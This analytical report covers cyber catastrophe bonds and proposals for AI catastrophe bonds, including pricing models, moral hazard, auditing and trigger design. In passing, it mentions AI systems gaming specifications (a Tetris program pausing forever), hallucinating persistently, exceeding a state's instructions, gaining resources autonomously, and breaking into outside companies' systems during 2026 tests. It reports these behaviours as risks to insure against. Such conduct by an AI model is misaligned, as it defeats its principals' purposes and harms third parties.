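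Sponsors and brokers have been trying other ways to reach the same investors. In August, *Beazley partnered with Integral ILS on new cyber ILS fund platform* (Evans, 2026) described a Bermuda platform for cyber investment funds. The same month, the broker Lockton Re arranged what it believes is the first industry-loss contract to cover property catastrophes and cyber events within one limit (Evans, 2026, *Lockton Re executes ILW covering property cat and cyber risks*).

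### What investors charge for cyber risk

The first four tradable bonds paid risk margins of 9.25% to 13%. The margins averaged more than eight times the expected loss, compared with about four times for other hard-to-model risks, such as meteorites and volcanoes. The next table gives the terms of three later or comparable deals. Its sources include Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) for Beazley and Artemis' *East Lane Re VII Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* for Chubb's second bond.

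| Bond | Sponsor's losses covered | Chance of any payout per year | Expected loss per year | Risk margin | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb, 2023 | One event above $600 million in North America or $400 million elsewhere | 2.14% | 1.39% | 9.25% | 6.7 |
| Beazley Class A, 2025 | One event, $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7.00% | 8.5 |
| Beazley Class B, 2025 | One event, $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9.00% | 6.9 |
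| Beazley Class C, 2025 | One event, $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.50% | 5.1 |
| Chubb, 2025 | All large events in a year, $600 million to $750 million | 1.86% | 1.57% | 8.50% | 5.4 |

Beazley sold $140 million of Class A, $100 million of Class B and $60 million of Class C. It therefore pays $25.1 million a year for cover with a modelled average annual payout of $3.7 million. That is nearly $7 for each dollar of expected payout, whereas the donors behind the pandemic bond paid $1.69.

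Capital was plentiful when the pandemic bond was sold in 2017, while the first tradable cyber bonds followed a sharp rise in the price of all catastrophe risk. These market conditions explain only part of the gap, because property bonds averaged a multiple of just 2.97 in 2025. Novelty doesn't fully explain it either. Pain shows that the first two bonds devoted to wildfire, sold in 2018, paid hardly more than other bonds with similar expected losses. He suggests that investors thought they understood what drives wildfire losses but not what drives cyber losses.

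There was reason to doubt the cyber models. Early versions estimated that a 1-in-100-year cyber catastrophe would cause insured US losses of more than 550% of annual premiums, while later versions estimated less than 300%. In one recent round of updates, two of the three main modelling firms raised their estimates for ransomware and cloud outages, while the third removed some of its most severe scenarios and its estimates of extreme losses fell. The broker Guy Carpenter found that the models disagreed most about the smallest companies, because each modelling firm fills in missing data about them differently. Even so, the cyber models now disagree no more than models of some natural hazards do, and less than terrorism models do.

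Beazley tried to reassure investors by giving two modelling firms its detailed underwriting data and showing investors both sets of results, which sponsors of property bonds rarely do. Its multiples have since fallen from 10.5–11.3 on two classes issued in 2024 to 5.1–8.5. AM Best thinks this openness may explain the fall better than fading novelty does, and warns that new sponsors may not get the same prices. The general decline in catastrophe bond margins probably contributed to the fall too.

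Investors also worry that a cyber catastrophe could hit their other holdings. A Guy Carpenter analysis found that major cyber incidents had little lasting effect on share prices, but none of those incidents came close to the size these bonds cover. Diversification among cyber bonds looks somewhat better. CyberCube simulated losses on the bonds issued in 2023 and found that, for one pair, one bond lost everything and the other lost nothing in close to 40% of the modelled outcomes. Insurers' clients use different technology, so a fault that causes heavy losses in one insurer's portfolio may not affect another's.

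### What counts as one cyber event

Beazley's bond covers each event separately, and investors lose money only if a single event costs Beazley more than $500 million. The payout therefore depends heavily on how the bond defines an event, especially on its hours clause, which limits the period over which Beazley can combine losses.

Hours clauses work fairly well for a cloud outage, which has a start and an end, but badly for malicious software that spreads quietly and is discovered at one company after another. Suppose such software costs Beazley $150 million a week for six weeks, or $900 million in all. If the contract treats everything caused by the software as one event, Class C investors lose their entire $60 million, Class B investors lose $75 million because the loss uses up three-quarters of their layer, and Class A investors lose nothing. But if an hours clause limits each event to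 one week, Beazley has six separate $150 million events and receives nothing.

Chubb's second bond largely avoids this problem by adding up losses over a year. An event counts if it costs Chubb at least $25 million, and the bond starts to pay once the total passes $600 million. If Chubb suffered the losses in the example, investors would lose all $150 million whether those losses counted as one event or six. The definition of an event would still matter if the same $900 million were split into 60 events of $15 million each, because none would count.

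Chubb offered investors a choice between this bond, which covers total losses over a year, and one that covered each event separately. The per-event version had an expected loss of 1.24% and a suggested margin of 6.75% to 7.25%, or 5.4 to 5.8 times the expected loss. Investors bought the annual version at a margin of 5.4 times its expected loss. AM Best had expected them to want a higher multiple for it, since many moderate losses can add up to a payout. If a fault in an AI model caused harm in many places over several months, covering the annual total would avoid much of the argument over where one event ends.

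### Wars and failures of infrastructure

Two exclusions cause most of the remaining uncertainty. One is the conventional exclusion in cyber policies for attacks that a state directs or controls. Applying it requires establishing who was behind an attack, and the law on how to do that is unsettled. If Beazley's clients lost $900 million in an attack that several governments blamed on another state, Beazley and its clients might dispute the claims for years, and the investors' loss would depend on the outcome.

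Most policies also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure. Beazley told investors this early on, because many believed cyber insurance would pay for an attack on a national power grid. However, insurers disagree on what counts as critical infrastructure. A grid failure can also lead to claims under property and other policies, and it may be unclear whether a cyber bond covers these.

An index of industry losses, such as the PERILS index used by Swiss Re's Matterhorn Re bond, does not remove the problem of differing war exclusions. If one insurer's policy excludes an attack and another's covers it, the same damage counts towards the index only at the second insurer. Pain warns that courts could still become involved, because such an index rests on the implicit assumption that war exclusions are the same everywhere.

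Insurers have begun to agree on some definitions. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit started in Britain in 2024, classifies large cyber events by how far they spread and how much they cost. Lloyd's and the Association of British Insurers also published a framework for defining major cyber events. If an independent body classified AI incidents in the same way, a bond's contract could refer to its classifications, though the body would need a record of consistent decisions before investors relied on it.

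### What Cumulus Re measures

Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bonds avoid disputes over insurance claims by basing payouts on how long cloud services are down. The 2026 bond gives the reinsurer $35 million of cover for 12 months against a long outage at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). It covers named regions in the United States and the European Union, grouped into three tiers by how much Hannover Re could lose there. Each tier has its own formula for calculating the payout from an outage.

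Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, modelled the risk and is also the calculation agent. AIR Worldwide had both roles in the pandemic bond. Investors do not have to rely on Amazon, Microsoft or Google to report their own failures, which is an advantage over the pandemic bond, where governments supplied the case counts. But they have to trust one firm to estimate the probability of an outage, measure any outage that occurs and decide whether to pay.

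Downtime is hard to measure because a cloud region provides hundreds of services and seldom fails completely. The contract must state which services have to be down, and for how many customers, before downtime starts to count. The 2025 bond covered particular services in certain US regions, as Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond* describes. The contract must also state whether a recovery restarts the count. Suppose a bond pays after 12 hours of downtime, and a region fails for ten hours, recovers for one and then fails for another ten. The bond pays only if the two failures are added together.

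A large outage at Amazon Web Services showed why the number of affected customers matters. According to Artemis, some customers may have lost service for more than 12 hours, long enough to trigger some ordinary cyber policies, but Parametrix judged that too few did for the outage to count as a catastrophe. Cumulus Re did not pay out in its first two years.

The bond is also the smallest of the designs sold so far. It began at $13.75 million in 2024 (Parametrix, *First-Ever Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond Issued*, 2024) and covers one narrow cause of loss in a much larger cyber portfolio. Hannover Re can accept a mismatch between downtime and its own losses on $35 million more easily than Beazley could on its main protection.

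### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed 8.5 million Windows machines around the world. Tradable cyber catastrophe bonds from Beazley, Chubb, AXIS and Swiss Re were in force at the time, as was the first Cumulus Re.

Insured losses were probably too small to trigger any of the bonds. Pain cites an Artemis headline from the time that described the bonds' price as stable and the uncertainty as palpable. Chubb's first bond matured and left the exchange in spring 2026, according to the Bermuda Stock Exchange's *Delisting of East Lane Re VII Ltd* (2026).

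The outage was a better test of whether investors knew what they had bought. Some reportedly had not realised that an accident could count as a covered event. Standard cyber insurance does not always include accidental failures, although clients can often add them, so whether a bond covered them depended on the policies behind it. Investors were also unsure at first whether a bond would cover business losses insured under other kinds of policy. Investors in hurricane bonds rarely face such questions about the event definition after a storm.

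The CrowdStrike outage also shows a limit of the parametric design. Cumulus Re's payout depends on downtime at cloud providers, but the faulty update crashed the machines of CrowdStrike's customers. A much more expensive failure of the same kind might therefore have caused Hannover Re large losses without triggering its bond. An indemnity bond would have paid out on those losses, provided the policies covered accidents.

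The episode did not deter buyers. Two months later, Beazley sold a $210 million bond, its largest at that point. But investors have not yet seen a cyber bond go through a loss calculation, a dispute over a war exclusion or a payout.

### Do cyber bonds cover attacks by AI?

The published summaries of the Beazley and Chubb bonds from December 2025 list the covered peril only as "cyber risks". They do not mention AI, either as a covered cause or as an exclusion. The full contracts are private and may be more specific.

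If an AI agent stole data from a client's network, an indemnity bond would normally treat this like theft by a human hacker, unless the client's policy or the reinsurance contract excluded it. The war exclusion might be harder to apply. It would cover an agent working for a state, but somebody would have to show whether the state had directed the attack or the agent had exceeded its instructions. Cumulus Re's published trigger refers to the length of an outage, not its cause, so an AI attack that shut down a cloud region could count in the same way as a power failure.

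Cyber bonds are much less likely to cover AI harms that do not involve a breach or failure of a computer system, such as when a model that is working normally gives bad medical advice to thousands of patients. Baker told Artemis that AI could make existing cyber losses more frequent or severe and create new points of failure that many firms share. It could also create new perils that cyber policies were never meant to cover. Cyber insurance might cover these perils anyway, other policies might cover them, or they might need a separate line of AI insurance.

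### How far the cyber example carries over to AI

Beazley won over investors who were unfamiliar with cyber risk by starting with a small private bond, which let them influence the design, and then selling tradable bonds on similar terms. In a 2020 survey, only 5% of the end-investors in catastrophe bonds and similar securities liked the idea of cyber risk. Beazley found its first buyers three years later. Pain reports that only about 10 to 15 investors took part across the early deals, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for a single natural catastrophe bond. An AI sponsor could also start with a private bond before selling tradable ones, and could approach investors and modelling firms that already study computer failures.

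Beazley insures many companies, and their ordinary claims help modellers estimate how often attacks succeed and what they cost. An AI developer has no comparable record of claims. If it wanted an indemnity bond, the insured loss would probably be its own legal liability, which courts can take years to settle.

The sponsor's position would also be different for an AI bond. Beazley does not write the software that fails or carry out the attacks, and it has a strong reason to choose its clients carefully because it keeps the first $500 million of losses from any event or reinsures them elsewhere. A developer that sponsored a bond on its own model would control the model's testing and release and hold much of the evidence about what went wrong. Investors in cyber bonds have never had to price that kind of moral hazard.

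## The proposals for AI catastrophe bonds and their claim to make developers safer

Under the published proposals for AI catastrophe bonds, a developer would sponsor a bond against harm from its own AI systems. The bond is meant to provide money for victims and to make developers safer, because investors would charge careless developers more. It would make developers safer only if the effect of this extra charge outweighed the moral hazard of passing their losses to investors.

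### A coupon that follows a safety score

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil published their proposal in AI Frontiers in January 2026. Weil is a law professor who works on liability for catastrophic AI risk. Reti is co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk, according to the biographies published with the essay. His firm could gain from a market that needs estimates of that risk.

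The developer would issue the bond through an SPV, as the sponsor of an ordinary catastrophe bond does. Reti and Weil's addition is a coupon in two parts:

developer's payment = base rate + surcharge

The surcharge would depend on the developer's score on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a standard, independent assessment of its safety practices and operational controls. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating, which lets a reliable borrower pay less interest. For illustration, suppose the base rate is 8% and the surcharge ranges from zero to 6%. On a $100 million bond, the developer with the best score would pay $8 million a year and the one with the worst would pay $14 million.

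Developers would have to publish technical and operational measures of risk and submit to outside audits. An industry consortium or standards authority could combine the results into one index. Reti and Weil count this disclosure as a benefit in itself, because investors could check the score against their own judgement. They expect the first bonds to be small and individually negotiated while the index is still being developed.

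Reti and Weil think some AI developers would voluntarily pay for bond cover while their legal liability remains unsettled. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, and courts have barely begun to decide how far developers are liable for such harms. A regulator could also make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a developer's licence, as regulators do with liability cover for nuclear plants and offshore drilling.

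Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be useful, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a sale could also fail because investors were short of money or because the trigger was vague. Comparing the margins that two developers pay on the same day would be a better guide to their relative risk.

The essay also claims that the incentive would reduce the chance of extinction-level disasters, because the precautions that prevent smaller disasters would also prevent these. No payout could help after an extinction-level disaster, and a reader of AI Frontiers objected that no courts would be left to decide on the payout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) likewise suggests that covering risks correlated with extinction may help to control them. The argument is plausible for precautions such as security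 controls that keep a model from attacking outside systems. But a developer could also lower its surcharge through measures that matter only for smaller accidents.

### Letting developers choose their own triggers

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, start from the misbehaviour of current systems and leave extinction aside. One of their examples is specification gaming, where a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. They mention a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another example is sustained hallucination, where a model keeps giving confident but false answers in a setting where accuracy matters.

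The paper does not list the events that should trigger a payout. It argues that if developers cannot foresee everything their systems might do, no regulator or scholar can write a list that will stay up to date. Each developer would instead define its own trigger before the sale. Accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would use those ratings to decide what return to demand. The paper predicts that investors would demand a higher yield if the trigger were too lenient, narrow or vague.

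Some of the harms the paper describes are far too small for a catastrophe bond. In one case, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after its Gemini model wrongly named a man as the owner of a betting site. Ordinary liability insurance suits claims of that size much better, and the paper says the bonds should complement such insurance by covering rarer and less predictable losses.

The paper also considers why a developer should not self-insure, since a fully collateralised bond does not pool risks across companies. It argues that the collateral guarantees compensation even after a loss that would bankrupt an insurer. That is an advantage over an insurer, but a developer could give victims the same guarantee by placing its own money in trust, and it would still have a reason to be careful because it would lose that money in a disaster. The bond's advantage over a trust is that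 the developer does not have to tie up its own capital.

### How the model prices a bond

The paper supports its proposal with a model of what investors would charge. An investor has one unit of money and must put all of it into either a safe asset or the bond. The safe asset returns r, so a 4% interest rate means r = 1.04. The bond returns R if nothing triggers it, and zero if something does. The investor believes that the chance of a trigger is p, and values an amount of money w at:

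u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

The constant a measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Each extra unit of money is worth less to the investor than the one before, so a possible loss matters more than a gain of the same size.

The safe asset is worth 1 − e^(−ar) to this investor. The bond is worth nothing with probability p and 1 − e^(−aR) with probability 1 − p. If the bond were the better choice, investors would rush to buy it and accept a lower return. If it were worse, they would hold out for a higher one. The market settles where the two are worth the same:

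1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR))

Solving this for R gives the return that the developer must offer:

R = −(1/a) ln(1 − (1 − e^(−ar))/(1 − p))

The logarithm is defined only if p is below e^(−ar). Otherwise, no return is high enough to sell the bond, because the value of money in this model never exceeds 1. Even an infinite return paid with probability 1 − p would be worth at most 1 − p, and the safe asset would be worth at least as much.

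The risk margin is R − r. With a = 1 and r = 1.04, a 2% chance of a trigger gives R = −ln(1 − 0.6465/0.98) = 1.078, a margin of 3.8 percentage points. A 5% chance gives R = 1.141, a margin of 10.1 points. The next table gives the results for other values of a. An investor with a = 0 cares only about the average return.

| Dislike of risk (a) | Highest p at which the bond can sell | Margin if p = 2% | Margin if p = 5% |
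|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any below 100% | 2.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 35.3% | 3.8 points | 10.1 points |
| 2 | 12.5% | 7.7 points | 23.0 points |
| 3 | 4.4% | 19.4 points | No sale |

With a = 1, the margin is about twice the expected loss, close to what investors charged for the pandemic bond. Beazley's 2025 cyber bond paid 5.1 to 8.5 times its expected loss, which would require a to be between 2 and 3 in this model. The formula is therefore correct but gives no usable price until somebody estimates a for real investors in AI risk. The model also overstates the investor's risk by assuming that the investor stakes everything on one bond, since catastrophe bond funds hold many. However, it understates the risk by leaving out the losses that an AI disaster would probably cause on the investor's shares.

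### What the two propositions prove

To connect p with safety, the paper gives each AI system an uncertain impact on the world. Its average is μ, and s measures how widely the investor thinks it might vary. The bond triggers if the impact is as bad as a threshold τ or worse. The paper assumes a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, for which:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The first proposition is that R falls as μ rises, so a system that investors expect to do more good is cheaper to insure. The second is that R rises with s whenever the threshold is worse than the average impact, as it would be for any system worth selling. A developer that makes its system easier to understand therefore pays less, even if the expected impact stays the same. Both propositions follow from the formulas, because R rises with p, and p falls when μ goes up or s goes down.

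The next table applies the formulas to invented values, with a = 1 and r = 1.04 as before.

| Case | μ | s | τ | p | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 3.4 points |
| Better average impact | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
| Less uncertainty | 0 | 0.8 | −4 | 0.7% | 1.2 points |
| Less uncertainty, but bad news | −1 | 0.8 | −4 | 2.3% | 4.4 points |
| Stricter trigger | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.5 points |

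The fourth row shows why disclosure might not benefit a developer. The second proposition holds μ constant, but an honest audit may reveal that a system is worse than investors had thought. Disclosing this raises the developer's margin from 3.4 to 4.4 points in the example. A developer that expects bad news would prefer to stay quiet, unless investors took its silence as a bad sign or the law required disclosure.

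The last row is a bigger problem for the proposal. The system is as dangerous as at the starting point, but the developer has written a trigger that only a much worse event would meet, and the margin drops by almost 3 points. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to punish narrow triggers, but in their own model investors accept a lower margin for them, because investors lose money only when a bond pays out. Investors would probably charge more for a vague trigger, since they could not estimate p. But a clear trigger that was almost impossible to meet would suit both investors and the developer, and only the victims would lose. An auditor or regulator acting for victims would have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

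The paper concludes that markets can govern AI risks if investors price them in this way. The model only partly supports this conclusion, because it shows how the price responds to investors' beliefs but doesn't include the developer's choice of how much care to take. It also assumes that nobody, including the developer, knows the true distribution of impacts, so nothing in the model makes investors' beliefs accurate.

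### Who takes care when investors pay

Suppose a disaster has a 4% chance of happening each year and would cause $500 million of damage, for which a court would hold the developer fully liable. A precaution costing $6 million a year would cut that chance to 2%. This would reduce the average damage by $10 million a year, more than the precaution costs, so society would be better off if the developer took it.

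The table shows how much the precaution would save the developer each year and whether a developer interested only in money would take it. The bond covers the entire $500 million.

| Arrangement | Developer that can pay $500 million | Developer that can pay only $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $10 million, takes it | $2 million, skips it |
| Bond with a fixed coupon | Nothing, skips it | Nothing, skips it |
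| Bond with a coupon that tracks the true risk | $20 million, takes it | $20 million, takes it |

In the last row, the coupon falls by two dollars for each dollar reduction in expected loss. The pricing model gives about this ratio between p = 2% and p = 5%. In Beazley's cyber bond, the difference in margin between Classes A and B was about four times the difference in expected loss. Between Classes B and C, it was about twice the difference in expected loss.

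For the developer that can pay its damages, a bond with a fixed coupon makes things worse, because investors bear the loss and the developer saves $6 million by skipping the precaution. A smaller bond would do less harm. If the developer kept at least $300 million of the loss, the precaution would still save it at least $6 million, enough to cover the precaution's cost.

A coupon that tracks risk restores and even strengthens the incentive, because investors charge more than the expected loss. This helps Reti and Weil's case more than they point out. Even if the index registered just 30% of the true fall in risk, the coupon would drop by $6 million and the precaution would pay for itself.

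The same leverage applies to measures that improve the score without improving safety. Suppose $1 million of paperwork would move the index as much as the $6 million precaution. The developer would save $20 million with either, so it would choose the cheaper paperwork, and the chance of a disaster would stay at 4%.

Economists call the developer with only $100 million judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court might award. It skips the precaution even without a bond, because it would never pay most of the loss. A bond with a fixed coupon would therefore reduce its care little or not at all, and victims would receive $500 million instead of $100 million. A coupon that tracks risk would also improve safety. But this developer would not buy the bond voluntarily. If investors charge twice the expected loss, the cover costs $40 million a year without the precaution, or $20 million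 with it, and protects the developer from an average loss of only $4 million.

A bond would therefore most improve the behaviour of developers that would buy one only if the law required it. Faure and Li (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* that compulsory cover makes sense only where an activity might cause serious damage and lead to insolvency. An AI catastrophe meets both conditions. The largest developers could pay for a $500 million accident, but any company would be judgment-proof against the disasters that Trout and colleagues consider, which have direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. For comparison, they put the health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion.

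Reti and Weil estimate that each developer would pay about $10 million a year in premiums, so a score good enough to halve the payment would save $5 million. By their account, the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A bond that small would create little moral hazard, but it would also pay for little extra safety.

### Could an index track real risk?

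The risk of a bond on Florida property depends on storms and buildings that modelling firms have studied for decades. An AI safety index would have to predict how much a developer's practices reduce the chance of an event that may never have happened. If five developers each had a 3% annual chance of a covered disaster, one would occur about every seven years, far too rarely to show whether the developers with good scores were safer. Credit rating agencies can check their grades against thousands of defaults, but an AI index would have to rely on smaller incidents and near misses, which may have different causes from a catastrophe.

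Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) agree that bond markets would probably need data that hardly exist for AI, and suggest producing some through an exercise like one the US government runs for terrorism insurance. The government has shared extreme terrorism losses with insurers since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and since 2016 it has asked them each year to estimate the cost of a hypothetical attack. Taking part became compulsory for most of them in 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. One scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, was estimated to cost more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, so a similar exercise for AI would be cheap.

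It would supply only some of the missing information. An insurer can estimate the cost of an imagined disaster without estimating its likelihood, but calculating a bond's expected loss requires both. The results also wouldn't show which developer was more likely to cause the disaster, and the index's surcharges would have to be based on that.

The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a three-year bond would span nine doublings. Reti and Weil's floating surcharge could be adjusted if auditors updated the score with every important new model. In Papyshev and colleagues' design, investors set the return when they buy the bond, so a developer that released a far riskier system six months later would pay nothing extra until it sold its next bond.

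Developers might also hide information the index depends on. According to Trout and colleagues, firms and their cyber insurers have sometimes turned to lawyers rather than safety engineers after an incident, and concealed the findings so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. An AI developer would have the same reason to hide a bad finding, and the finding would also raise the coupon it pays.

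### Auditors paid by the companies they rate

Both proposals depend on auditors, whom the developer would probably pay. Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest, and before 2008 they gave their highest grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. Papyshev and colleagues call this a legitimate concern with known remedies. A neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Rules would bar auditors from selling consulting to the developers they rate or taking a fee that depends on the sale of the bond. An oversight board would pick some reports at random for peer review and punish auditors for bias or incompetence.

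These rules would remove the most obvious reasons to flatter a client, but they would give an auditor little reason to be right. Trout and colleagues make the same criticism of the firms that already test and certify AI systems. The United Kingdom alone may have more than 500 such firms. Few if any are certified by the national accreditation body, and none has a financial stake that matches the risk it assesses. An insurer pays when its own judgement is wrong, whereas investors in an AI bond would pay for the auditor's mistakes, and Papyshev and colleagues do not expect investors to know much about AI safety. Their proposed ban on contingent pay would even prevent a developer or regulator from paying auditors more for accurate ratings.

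The paper is also unclear about what auditors would measure. In one passage, auditors estimate μ and s, the figures the pricing model needs. In another, the paper says that auditors cannot predict what a system will do and would certify only that its developer follows the best available practices. Certifying practices is more realistic, but investors would then have to guess how much those practices reduce p.

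### Has insurance made other industries safer?

Insurers have sometimes reduced harm. Trout and colleagues recount how insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. Insurers' inspectors and engineers also contributed to a 50% fall in workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945. More recently, researchers used pooled malpractice claims to find safer methods of anaesthesia, and both deaths and premiums fell. Technology and the law were also changing, so these cases do not isolate the effect of insurance. The accidents were also frequent, so insurers had many claims to learn from.

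In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sets these successes against the failures that critics have collected. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. He says nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm despite moral hazard, and asks under what conditions it does. He argues that it has the most potential to do so for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because harming strangers may not reduce a company's sales the way injuring its buyers does.

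By that standard, AI catastrophes are a promising case. Trout argues that AI developers would take too little care without insurance because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its competitors. But he thinks insurers would realise this potential only under favourable conditions, and catastrophe bonds meet few of them.

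An insurer can inspect a client, coach its staff, fund safety research, make cover conditional on a safety standard and refuse a claim if the client broke the terms. Bond investors have fewer options. They can leave part of the loss with the sponsor, charge a risky sponsor more or refuse to buy. After the sale, they normally have no right to inspect anything, and if they dislike what the developer does, they can only sell the bond.

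Götze and Gürtler found that sponsors of indemnity catastrophe bonds took less care before disasters. This is the most direct evidence on catastrophe bonds, and it is discouraging. Those sponsors could choose which houses to insure but couldn't control the hurricane, whereas an AI developer also controls the hazard and so has more ways to be careless.

### Bonds beside a developers' mutual and a government backstop

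Trout and colleagues treat catastrophe bonds as a small part of a larger plan. They expect private insurers to cope, under strain, with AI disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, they discuss four mechanisms that could work together: a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop.

The developers would own the mutual and insure each other through it. US nuclear operators have such a company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the report describes as critical to the industry's self-regulation. Members of a mutual have a reason to inspect each other, since each pays for the others' accidents and all of them would suffer if one disaster turned the public against AI. They could also share the cost of safety research. But only a handful of companies would join, and a flaw common to their models could harm all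 of them at once. They also compete fiercely and might not want rivals to see their systems.

The report's precedent for the backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, which divides US nuclear liability into three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. A government that promised similar coverage for AI could demand security measures, transparency or premiums in return. It could also share scores from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private auditor could produce.

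Bonds would add money from outside the insurance industry. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could add much, because full collateral makes them expensive, and estimate that they make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. They are also sceptical of Reti and Weil's idea that bond prices would show how dangerous AI is. Developers know far more than investors do, so somebody must still do a costly assessment before a sale. They conclude that a bond cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits.

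*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reaches a similar ranking for failures of an AI model that many companies use. It sees insurers jointly owned by companies with similar AI risks as the next plausible private step. A government backstop would have the most capacity but the weakest political support, because no AI disaster has yet forced a government to act. The paper says bonds have not appeared because there is no accepted measurement to trigger them.

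*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a corresponding author who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. A finding that bonds cannot replace underwriting and audits suits that company's business, just as a market in AI bonds would suit Reti's. Weil is one of the report's many listed authors, although the report states that they do not all endorse every claim.

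The choice between these mechanisms also affects what a law should require. Reti and Weil would let a regulator require a minimum amount of bond cover. Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks. It would encourage a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, and forbid a developer from using an insurer it alone owns. The specialist insurer could monitor its members between bond sales, which investors cannot do.

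The two ideas are compatible if the mutual sponsors the bond, rather than each developer. The mutual would inspect its members, charge them according to risk and pay the first losses itself, much as Beazley does with cyber events. Investors would then have a sponsor with a financial reason to prevent a disaster, although the companies that might cause one would still own the mutual.

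## What could serve as a trigger for an AI disaster

An AI catastrophe bond needs a trigger that an independent firm can check. Reti and Weil mention three kinds in their AI Frontiers proposal: court-awarded damages, measurable events, and AI-related losses across the industry. A measurable event could be the harm itself or the technical failure behind it. A bond could also rely on the incident reports that new laws require from developers.

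### Five things a bond could measure

| Candidate | What the contract would measure | Who reports it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deaths, or customer-hours without power or cloud service | Health authorities, utilities, outage monitors | Hours for outages, days or weeks for deaths |
| Technical event | A model gaining unauthorised access, money or computing power | The developer, the victim or an outside evaluator | Days to months, depending on when somebody notices |
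| Official report | An incident report under an AI safety law | The developer, to a regulator | Within about two weeks of the developer learning of it |
| Industry losses | Losses from AI across all developers | A loss-estimating firm | Probably more than three months |
| Court damages | What a court orders the developer to pay | The court | Years |

Harm is the easiest trigger to measure. Power cuts, for example, can be measured in customer-hours, so one that leaves 3 million customers without service for eight hours comes to 24 million customer-hours. Utilities routinely count customers without power, and Parametrix already measures cloud outages for the Cumulus Re bonds. But storms and equipment faults also cause large power cuts, so a bond triggered by harm alone would mostly insure against those. It would also miss slow or scattered harm, such as deaths from bad medical advice that occur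 over several years in different hospitals.

A trigger based on a technical event could pay out earlier, perhaps before anyone is hurt. Reti and Weil's example is an AI system that autonomously gains access to resources above a certain threshold. A reader of AI Frontiers asked what it means for an AI to control resources, since a fund could be in the name of a person who does whatever the AI wants. A technical event can also happen without a disaster. Several AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, and a bond that paid out on any unauthorised access might have cost investors their principal even though there was very little harm.

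The advantage of using an official report as the trigger is that the law already defines the event and sets a deadline for reporting it. The weakness is that the developer writes the report and the public doesn't see it.

An index of industry losses would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, as AI Frontiers points out, but somebody would still have to decide which losses came from AI. Property Claim Services can add up hurricane losses because insurers know which claims came from the storm. A bond tied to the index might also pay the wrong sponsor. Suppose five developers each have a bond that pays when AI losses across the industry pass $2 billion. A $3 billion disaster caused by one developer would trigger payouts to all five, including the four that owe nothing, while a developer that caused an $800 million disaster would receive nothing. Reti and Weil add that sharing the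 cost of failures could weaken each developer's reason to be careful, and they suggest charging riskier developers more to offset this.

Court-awarded damages match the developer's liability most closely, but victims would wait years for the money. If a trial and appeals took seven years, a three-year bond would have to hold its collateral for four years after maturity. Even at 2% a year on $100 million, that would cost the sponsor another $8 million. Many cases also never reach a judgment. In August 2025 Meta settled a lawsuit over its chatbot's false claims about the activist Robby Starbuck by taking him on as a consultant. Because no court awarded damages, the case would not have triggered a payout.

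The next table scores the candidates on the five qualities that Madhav and colleagues want in a trigger. It also scores them on whether the measurement tracks the loss and whether it shows that AI was responsible. The scores are rough judgements based on the data available in late 2026.

| Quality | Harm | Technical event | Official report | Industry losses | Court damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
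| Simple | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Transparent | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Objective | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Verifiable | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Pre-agreed | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Follows the loss | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Shows AI's role | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

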